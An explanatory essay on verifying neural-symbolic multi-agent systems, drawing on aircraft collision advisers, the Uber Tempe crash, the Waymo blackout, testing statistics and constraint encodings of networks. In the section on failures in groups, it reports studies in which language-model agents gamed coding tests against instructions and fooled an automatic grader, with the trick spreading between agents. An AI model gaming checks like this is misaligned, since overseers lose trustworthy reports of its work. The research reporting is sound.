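# The case for building formal verification tools for safety-critical systems of neural-symbolic agents

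## The systems, the tools and the argument

A neural-symbolic agent perceives its surroundings through a neural network and chooses its actions by programmed rules. Several such agents acting in a shared environment form a neural-symbolic multi-agent system. Formal verification means proving, by mathematical or automated reasoning, that every behaviour of a model meets a stated property. Since 2020 a small group of researchers, originally at Imperial College London, has built tools that attempt such proofs for groups of neural-symbolic agents. They argue that the work is urgent because such agents will control vehicles, aircraft and robots.

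### Perceiving by network, acting by rule

In a car, for example, a camera might send images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data rather than from written instructions. The network's output might amount to "obstacle, 30 metres ahead". Ordinary code then applies the brakes if the obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance. An engineer can read the braking rule and check it, but nobody can check millions of weights by reading them. Networks are also fragile. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can exploit this fragility, in some cases with changes to an image too small for a person to notice.

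The researchers' main example is VerticalCAS, a prototype aircraft collision adviser. Once a second it takes in the relative height of another aircraft, the climb rate, and the time left before the two aircraft meet horizontally. A neural network then scores nine possible pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and several strengths of "climb" and "descend". The pilot follows the top-scoring advice by a fixed rule, holding the aircraft's climb rate if it already complies and otherwise accelerating within the range the advice permits. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, treat the pilot and the adviser as one agent, with the advice as its perception and the acceleration as its action.

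Earlier work on VerticalCAS had the other aircraft fly level throughout. Akintunde and colleagues gave that aircraft its own adviser and pilot, so each pilot's response changes the inputs to the other's network a second later. Such a system, in which the agents' actions change what they perceive next, is called a closed loop. A network's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to behaviour in a closed loop, because the system's own actions determine which inputs the network receives. Adding a second pilot also allows new questions, such as whether the first pilot has a strategy that keeps the aircraft apart whatever the second pilot does, which is a stronger requirement than that they could stay apart.

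The word "neurosymbolic" is now used much more broadly. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies it to systems such as VeriPlan, which couples a language-model planner to a model checker, a program that compares a plan with logical rules. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes an engineering system where learned models propose actions and a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits before it is executed. In those designs, the symbolic part checks the neural part's output during operation. In a neural-symbolic agent as the Imperial group defines it, by contrast, the rules act on the network's output even when it is wrong, so any guarantee has to come from analysing the two together.

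### What a proof covers and a test does not

Verification starts from a model and a specification. For VerticalCAS, the model consists of the networks' weights, the pilot's rule, and equations for how height and climb rate change each second. The specification is the property to be checked, written in a precise language, usually a temporal logic, which has symbols for "in every possible future" and "after k steps". *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) uses a specification that means "after k seconds, the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in height, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot picks".

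A test picks one starting state and runs the system forward. In one of the article's experiments, the first aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards another that is flying level somewhere between 129 and 133 feet below it. That interval contains infinitely many starting heights, and the pilot in the model has up to three possible responses each second, so no number of tests can cover every case. A verifier checks the whole interval at once by translating the question into a set of constraints. A solver then searches for any starting height and sequence of responses that satisfy the constraints and end with the aircraft within 100 feet of each other. If there is no solution, the specification holds for the entire interval. Any solution is a counterexample, meaning a concrete starting state and run that break the specification.

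In this experiment the solver found an unsafe run. The adviser issued "climb" three times in a row, the pilot accelerated upwards at a quarter of gravity, and after three seconds the aircraft were 97.7 feet apart. Working backwards through the article's equations of motion gives a starting height of 129 feet, at the edge of the interval. The same response closes the gap by about 31.3 feet from any starting height, so a tester who started at 132 feet and got the same advice would have measured 100.7 feet and recorded a pass. Neither run is a collision, because the aircraft still had 22 seconds before they met horizontally and the pilot's aircraft was already climbing away. With a gentler descent of 19.5 feet per second, the verifier proved the aircraft safe from every height in the interval at each of the ten time steps the researchers examined.

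The value of such an answer depends on the verifier. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one can settle every question in its class, given enough time. A "proved" from an unsound verifier can't be trusted, but a sound verifier can be very useful even if it is incomplete. Such tools typically work with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If nothing in this set is dangerous, the real system is safe. Otherwise, the tool may be unable to tell whether the real system could ever produce the dangerous behaviour.

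Akintunde and colleagues accepted heavier computation to get both soundness and completeness. They considered only bounded properties, which concern a fixed number of time steps, because no algorithm can settle every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

### Where the argument comes from

The claim that such tools deserve support appears in a few papers. The 2020 conference paper by Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio introduced the mathematical model of agents and the two-aircraft study. Their 2021 journal article, which grew out of a different 2020 conference paper about a single neural agent, treats only the adviser as the agent and the pilot as part of the environment. Kouvaros surveyed the programme in 2023. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended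 the programme to any number of agents.

These authors all assert that the work is needed, but none defends the claim at length. In 2021 Akintunde and colleagues called it "essential" to verify and validate machine-learning components before they enter safety-critical systems, as engineers already do with conventional software. Kouvaros writes of an "urgent need", and Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell of a "pressing need". Each paper gives the claim a few sentences at the start or end, and the rest is mathematics and experiments. That is normal in a technical literature whose readers mostly agree already. But these authors are also building the tools, and a sceptic would want to see each step of the argument.

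The fuller rationale comes from a funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The 2020, 2021 and 2023 papers all acknowledge funding from its Assured Autonomy programme, and the 2020 and 2023 papers also acknowledge the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. DARPA (2017) announced the programme with driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft in mind. According to the programme description, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, older methods fall short because machine learning lacks the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness, and because existing safety standards rely on system testing, mainly concern systems with a human in the loop, and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service.

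By January 2020 the programme had finished its first phase, and teams had shown their methods on a small aircraft taxiing on an airfield, an off-road military vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) still described formal safety assurances as lagging behind the technology, and the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before real-world deployment.

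Six years later, DARPA opened another related programme, *CLARA*, which invited proposals in February 2026. It aims to integrate machine learning and automated reasoning tightly enough that the combination yields proofs. Grosof (2026), the programme's manager, writes in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that machine learning is broadly applicable but offers weak assurance, while automated reasoning has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. CLARA would build logic into the learned parts, whereas the Imperial tools analyse networks that are already trained. The new programme probably reflects both a real need and a problem that is hard to solve with money.

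### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument looks something like this. The wording is a reconstruction, and no single paper contains all of it.

1. Neural-symbolic multi-agent systems will operate where failure can kill people or destroy property.
2. Testing cannot give the confidence that such uses need.
3. Formal verification can establish things that tests cannot.
4. Existing tools, made for purely programmed agents or for a single network, do not cover the combination.
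5. The guarantees are worth their cost, given the alternatives.

Therefore, tools for verifying neural-symbolic multi-agent systems deserve investment.

The first, third and fourth premises are factual claims, though the first is a forecast. The second is mostly factual, but the word "need" implies a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate. The fifth is a value judgement that relies on facts about prices and rival methods.

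There is good reason to accept the forecast in the first premise. Akintunde and colleagues point to platoons of autonomous vehicles, whose designers commonly leave vision to a neural network and decisions to control logic. That division may not last, since designers may hand both perception and decisions to large learned models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that vehicles, drones and robots increasingly incorporate foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. But they recommend restoring the division, so that networks produce an explicit symbolic picture of the world and separate, checkable reasoning acts on it. If designers take that advice, neural-symbolic agents will become more common.

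Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual testing measures (a model's accuracy, the variety of its test inputs, how many of its neurons the tests activate) provide limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. An opponent will answer that good testing no longer samples at random, and that algorithms can now search for failures in simulation, even in systems too complex to verify. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews such algorithms and gives that complexity as a reason to use them. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches how to find failures and estimate their probability before it covers formal methods. Its readers would see the two as parts of one toolkit, which is a weaker position than the second premise needs.

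The aircraft example makes the third premise hard to dispute in principle. The objection is that, in practice, a proof covers only a model and a specification that somebody wrote down, and current tools can handle only small models. The tool-builders concede the limit on size, and Akintunde and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that verifying small systems is feasible but scale is the challenge.

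The Imperial group's claim to novelty rests on the fourth premise, which is the most technical. Model checkers for multi-agent systems have long existed, but Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell identify two assumptions behind them: that the designer knows the number of agents in advance, and that the agents were written in a traditional programming language. The first assumption fails for a robot swarm of unspecified size, and the second fails for agents that contain neural networks. Verifiers for neural networks check a network in isolation, testing for example whether small changes to an image alter its label, but they do not model rules that act on the output or any later time steps. A third family of tools handles closed loops, but Akintunde and colleagues note that these tools treat the entire controller as a neural network, with no programmed decision-making beside it.

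Engineers might be able to close that gap without a dedicated tool by verifying the parts separately and joining the results with contracts, which record what each part assumes and what it guarantees. For example, a contract might require the perception network to locate any obstacle to within two metres in daylight, and the braking rule would then rely only on that guarantee. Zheng and colleagues favour this kind of approach. They also stress that a proof about a network gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements of the surrounding system. The Imperial group makes a similar complaint about verifying networks alone, but the two groups disagree about how to make the connection.

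The remaining issue is cost. The main alternative to proof is often run-time assurance rather than testing. Run-time assurance monitors a system in operation and switches to a trusted fallback when the system nears a limit. In taxiing trials that DARPA reported in 2020, the assurance software detected an obscured camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes a similar approach to negotiating language-model agents. It checks individual messages as the agents exchange them, deliberately giving up the completeness of model checking to keep pace with a live system. If monitors and fallbacks provide most of the safety at a fraction of the cost, the fifth premise fails for a large share of applications. It would hold up best where no simple fallback exists, as with an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop the way a taxiing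 one can.

The argument needs this last premise because the conclusion does not follow from the other four alone. Investing in tools is a smaller commitment than forbidding deployment without a proof, although the word "essential" in the 2021 article suggests the larger one. A ban would depend on what verifiers can do when it takes effect, but investment can make sense while the tools still handle only toy problems, provided there is some reason to expect that money and time will improve them.

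## Why testing may miss dangerous failures

The argument's first premise is a forecast that neural-symbolic agents will work where failure can kill. Something close to this has already happened with road vehicles. An automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's record of the last ten seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash is also relevant to the second premise, that testing cannot give enough confidence, because Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

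### A changing label and a fixed rule

The car divided its work much as a neural-symbolic agent does. A perception system combined signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The car then used programmed rules to predict where the object would go and select a response.

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. These rules look reasonable for an object whose label stays the same, but the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if the perception system kept labelling that person a pedestrian, which it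 never did in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
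| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and directly in its way |

Each time the software relabeled the woman, it discarded the record of how she had moved, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along a lane.

A different rule then delayed the brakes. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, the software waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.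 The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked 2.5 seconds before impact. It had about 47 metres left then and needed about 42 to stop within its own limits on braking. But the software predicted at that point that the "bicycle" would carry on along the next lane, and by the time it detected an emergency, the car had about 22 metres left.

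Volvo, which made the car, had installed its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator, who was looking at a phone and would otherwise probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. Besides the software, it also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. In a mailing-list discussion headed *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, one contributor argued that an ordinary hazard review should have caught the poor set of object categories. That seems right, and it limits what the crash can show. A great deal of driving did not reveal a flaw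 in how two parts fitted together, but a careful engineer with a list of hazards might have found it without a proof. And since Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, a specification from the same team might well have left them out too.

### Failures that appear only in groups

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, explained what followed in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is the safest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked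 in smaller outages.

Waymo's data recorded 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. The company told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, counted at least three such cars. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

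Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considered this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' own software. Waymo's staffing levels are consistent with that view. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If one in ten of the 800 cars in the blackout had requested help at the same moment, they would have outnumbered the assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, points out that some Waymo cars were also blocking others, so freeing one might mean moving another first. He says this is hard to manage for a company that treats each car as independent.

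A test of one car at one dead traffic light would have missed the failure. The car would have stopped, requested help, received an answer and driven on. The failure required hundreds of cars sharing one small pool of assistants. A simulation of the whole fleet, or even an estimate of how many requests a citywide outage would produce, could have exposed the shortage without a proof.

In groups, agents built on language models can copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. In teams, agents could open a record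 of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, without labelling anyone's work. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Some of the cheating had little to do with teammates. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one line in the team instructions, which told agents that a submission only had to pass the visible tests to count as accepted. When agents working alone received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

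Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a cheat that nobody planted, unlike the first cheat in most of Vaid's experiments. DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on 71 open mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through a shared library, and the grader marked the other 34 problems as solved.

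Language-model agents can pick up a trick by reading about it, but a neural-symbolic agent with fixed rules can't, so Vaid's percentages don't show how often such agents would fail. Still, how any agent behaves alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, because the other agents change its inputs, as the two aircraft in the VerticalCAS example do to each other. Vaid discovered this by testing, so the experiments are a good argument for testing agents together rather than one at a time.

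### How many hours without a failure are enough

Engineers might test the whole group under realistic conditions and see no failure in n hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn equals ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. Even if every one of Uber's 50,000 earlier trips had counted as a failure-free trial of one unchanged system, the bound would have been about one fatal crash in 17,000 trips.

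In aviation, the usual target for a function such as flight control is no more than one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with ten thousand units running continuously. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested, and the time needed rises to 54 years.

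At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so 10,000 copies on test would take 114 years to produce a single failure. (That is the average wait for one failure. A 95% bound would take three times as long.)

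When a program fails a test, engineers normally repair it, and the repairs should make it more reliable. Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from that improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the quickest of the six programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years.

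Other specialists differ slightly on how far software reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful and described a meaningful case in which engineers can quantify reliability, but doubted that they could do so in every case.

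The 3/n bound applies to one program under one set of conditions. After a repair or any other software update, hours spent testing the old program count towards the new one only if engineers can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. With ordinary code, they can sometimes confine a change to one function, but retraining a neural network may alter every weight, which makes this much harder to show.

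Waymo says that its cars crossed 7,000 dead traffic lights without incident during the San Francisco blackout. If the crossings were independent, they would put the rate of incidents below about one in 2,300. Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars need not ask for help at dead lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The change is probably an improvement, but even that modest bound applies to the policy Waymo has replaced.

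Driverless cars have an easier standard to meet than aircraft, because they are compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than people. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At 25 mph, the human rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours, so the aviation target is about 270 times stricter.

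### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles in December 2025. According to KQED, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city.

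Testing on this scale can support real conclusions. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. If Waymo compared its cars with people driving on similar streets, and counted crashes the same way for both, an 88% reduction is hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. Human drivers would average about one death in 100 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths over that distance has an upper bound of three deaths. On mileage alone, it might still be nearly three times as dangerous as human drivers. More driving will quickly narrow this uncertainty. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could demonstrate before selling cars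 to the public, and this kind of fleet mileage accumulates while the public is already riding in the cars.

Averages per mile also hide failures that affect many cars together. Waymo presented its 88% figure at a hearing about its stalled cars. The figure is consistent with the stalls, because more than 1,500 stoppages in one evening can leave a fleet's record of serious crashes unchanged. The 3/n formula also requires independent trials, and the 800 cars were not independent because they ran the same software in the same power cut.

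### Simulation and statistical certificates

RAND proposed simulators as one remedy, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. Simulators endanger nobody and can run faster than real time. Ten thousand computers, each simulating a system at 1,000 times its real speed, would cover 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli had little faith in accelerated tests of real-time systems, because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and checking whether an output is right often takes longer than producing it. Computers are now fast enough that this objection probably no longer applies to small models such as VerticalCAS. It still has some force for cars, whose simulators may have to generate realistic camera images.

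Engineers can also use a simulator to concentrate on rare events, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose that low sun and a crossing pedestrian coincide once in a million trips, and that the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. Real driving would produce one such crash every 10 million trips. Engineers can instead make the coincidence happen in half of all simulated trips, so that 100 trips yield about five crashes. They then correct for this by counting each crash as 1/500,000 of a crash, the ratio of the coincidence's real frequency to its simulated one. Five crashes in 100 trips become one in 10 million, matching the real rate.

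The correction depends on knowing how often the coincidence really occurs, and the crashes are only as realistic as the simulated world. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have handled 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle, the NTSB reports. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But this test of Volvo's braking assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a steady speed. With ideal sensors, Uber's software would presumably not have kept changing its label for the pedestrian, so a simulation of Uber's car under the same assumptions would probably have missed the fault.

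Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for regulated AI, modelled on aircraft certification. A regulator sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is below the limit. The method works for networks of any size and needs no access to their weights. A developer who materially updates the system must certify it again.

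The sampling tool RoMA starts from a single input, such as an image, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong label. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and uses it to estimate the probability that a score crosses a danger threshold. If the limit on that probability is as strict as one in a billion, the relevant scores lie about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of ten thousand copies will almost certainly contain none of them. The estimate then depends on the assumption that scores still follow the fitted curve far beyond the sampled data.

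Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails if the scores are not normally distributed. They cite a test on text with random typing errors, where the scores were often not normal but RoMA still came close, estimating 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That gap of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

The method extends the result from single images to a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Ensuring with 99% confidence that the average understates the true failure rate by no more than a margin t takes ln(100)/(2t²) samples. If t is one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Drawing 4.6 billion samples and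 seeing no failures would bound the failure rate at one in a billion with the same confidence, and would take 77 minutes at that speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic emergency braking system, with separate allowances for glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. It is a proposal with no measured results. It adopts aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, but the sampling yields a probability per image. By the conversion in Butler and Finelli, a system that processes ten images a second, and fails whenever it misreads one, would have to misread fewer than three in 100 trillion to meet that limit. The certificate also covers only the stated range of conditions, so a run-time monitor must detect when the car is outside it. The certificate looks more useful for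 looser limits, such as one error in 10,000 images, or for supplying a bound on perception error to a larger safety argument.

### Which claims testing can support

Each of these methods suits some claims and not others.

| Claim | What could support it | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can fail in this situation | one failed test, on the road or in simulation | whether a simulated failure would happen in reality |
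| Injury crashes are rarer than with human drivers | millions of miles of fleet data | the next software version, new cities, events that hit every car at once |
| Deaths are rarer than with human drivers | hundreds of millions of miles, or billions for a precise rate | how safe the cars were before they had driven that far |
| Failure is rarer than a stated limit under stated conditions | importance sampling or a statistical certificate | conditions outside the range, and how faithful the simulator is |
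| There is less than one failure per billion hours of real operation | testing alone cannot support this in any practical time | |
| No starting state in a given range leads to failure within k steps | a proof, unless the states are few enough to test one by one | whether the model matches the real system |

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls standard testing methods "fundamentally insufficient" for safety-critical systems because a test checks one input and not the whole set. This claim is too broad, because if the public will accept cars that are somewhat safer than human drivers, tests and fleet data can eventually show whether cars meet that standard, and no proof about a model could replace them. The argument that testing is insufficient is much stronger for systems that must meet aviation's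 safety target and for claims that something never happens.

In the VerticalCAS experiments with the faster descent, the verifier found a failure that would occur from any starting height below about 131.3 feet, if the adviser gives the same advice across the whole interval from 129 to 133 feet. Tests that chose the starting height at random, and one of three pilot responses at random each second, would hit this failure about 2% of the time, so 140 tests would very probably have revealed it. With the gentler descent, 140 tests without a failure would have shown only that failures occur in less than about 2% of runs, whereas the verifier ruled them out in the model.

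## How a verifier checks a system of neural-symbolic agents

Akintunde and colleagues obtained the VerticalCAS results with VenMAS, a tool that turns a system and its specification into constraints for Gurobi, a commercial solver. The constraints have a solution exactly when the system can violate the specification. The third premise, that proofs can establish things tests cannot, depends on this translation being exact. The fourth, that existing tools do not cover neural-symbolic systems, depends on whether older tools could have done the same.

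### A model of agents that perceive and act

Akintunde and colleagues call their model a neural interpreted system. It extends the interpreted system, a standard model of programmed agents that dates from the 1980s. Each agent has a private state and a percept, and can base its decisions only on these.

| Part of the model | What it does | In the two-aircraft study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private state | holds the agent's information about itself | the aircraft's climb rate |
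| Percept | holds the agent's latest reading of its surroundings | the latest advice |
| Observation function | computes the next percept with neural networks | nine networks, and a step that picks the highest-scoring advice |
| Protocol | lists the actions the agent may take | hold the climb rate if it complies with the advice, otherwise choose one of two accelerations |
| Transition function | updates the private state | adds the acceleration to the climb rate |
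| Environment | holds the state of the world outside the agents | relative height, both climb rates, time until the aircraft meet horizontally |

In each cycle, every agent uses its current percept to pick an action that its protocol permits, and all the agents act simultaneously. The agents' private states and the environment then change. Finally, each agent's network takes the new environment as input and produces the percept for the next cycle.

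For example, the second aircraft might be 50 feet above the first and climbing at 5 feet per second while the first descends at 5. They will meet horizontally in 25 seconds, and the latest advice to both pilots is "clear of conflict". If both pilots hold their climb rates, the second aircraft is 60 feet above the first a second later. Each adviser has a separate network for each possible previous advice, so the first aircraft's adviser now runs its "clear of conflict" network on 60, −5, 5 and 24. The second aircraft's adviser does the same with −60, 5, −5 and 24, because the first aircraft is below it and the two climb rates swap places.

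If the first pilot's new advice is "descend", a descent of 5 feet per second may be too slow to comply, and the pilot must then accelerate downwards. If the pilot accelerates at 9.33 feet per second squared, one of the eleven accelerations in the model, and the second pilot keeps climbing at a steady rate, the separation grows to 74.7 feet by the end of the next second. A real pilot could accelerate at any rate within a range, but the model includes only two values from that range.

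The method requires every function in the model to be piecewise linear, meaning that the inputs divide into regions and, within each region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Networks built from ReLUs, where ReLU(x) is the larger of 0 and x, meet this condition. So do the equations for height and climb rate, because each step lasts exactly one second. If a system's equations are not piecewise linear, Akintunde and colleagues suggest approximating them with ones that are, but a proof would then apply only to the approximation.

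### What it means to have a strategy

The specifications use a step-limited version of alternating-time temporal logic, a language for describing what a group of agents can bring about. The main specification, ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe, means that the first aircraft ("own") has a strategy to be safe after k steps. "Safe" means more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft.

For one step, the formula is true if the first pilot can choose an acceleration that leads to safety whichever permitted acceleration the second pilot picks. For two steps, the first pilot needs an acceleration that leaves such a choice available one second later, whatever the second pilot does in the meantime. Every extra second adds another choice by the first pilot, which must work for every acceleration the second pilot is permitted to pick.

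The other specification in the study is ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe, where "int" is the intruder aircraft. It means that the intruder cannot prevent safety, because for each of its actions some response leads to safety. This is easier to satisfy, since the response may depend on what the intruder does in that same second.

Two people who meet in a corridor illustrate the difference. Each steps towards the left or right wall at the same moment, and they can pass only if they choose different walls. Neither has a choice that guarantees passing, so ⟪own⟫X pass is false. But for each choice one of them makes, the other has a choice that would let them pass, so ⟦int⟧X pass is true.

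A true verdict on ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe means that the agent "own" has a strategy for being safe at step k, but not necessarily at the steps before it. The aircraft could therefore be within 100 feet of each other after two seconds and still satisfy the specification for three seconds. A user can require safety at every step by nesting one formula inside another, but the experiment used the simple form.

The logic also lets a strategy depend on facts the pilot cannot observe. The first pilot in the model knows only a climb rate and the latest advice. If hard acceleration works from a relative height of 48 feet and gentle acceleration works from 52, the specification can hold from both heights, even though the pilot cannot tell them apart. The proof would show that a good choice exists for each height, but not that the pilot could know which to make.

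### From a network to linear constraints

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two tiny networks with the same layout and three ReLUs each. One returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has less tidy weights and seems to do roughly the same. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all within 0.21 of the correct answer.

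But for the inputs 100 and 0, the second network returns 107.9. One of its ReLUs computes max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. When x₁ is more than 11.3 times x₂, the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and no longer offsets the contribution of another ReLU. All three of Bollig's examples gave good results, but the sum is positive in each of them, so they did not test this case.

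A verifier therefore has to consider both cases for every ReLU. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, Akintunde and colleagues represent its output, x = ReLU(z), with four constraints and an extra variable, δ, which must be 0 or 1.

| Constraint | When δ = 1 | When δ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ z | x ≥ z | x ≥ z |
| x ≤ uδ | x ≤ u | x ≤ 0 |
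| x ≤ z − l(1 − δ) | x ≤ z | x ≤ z − l |

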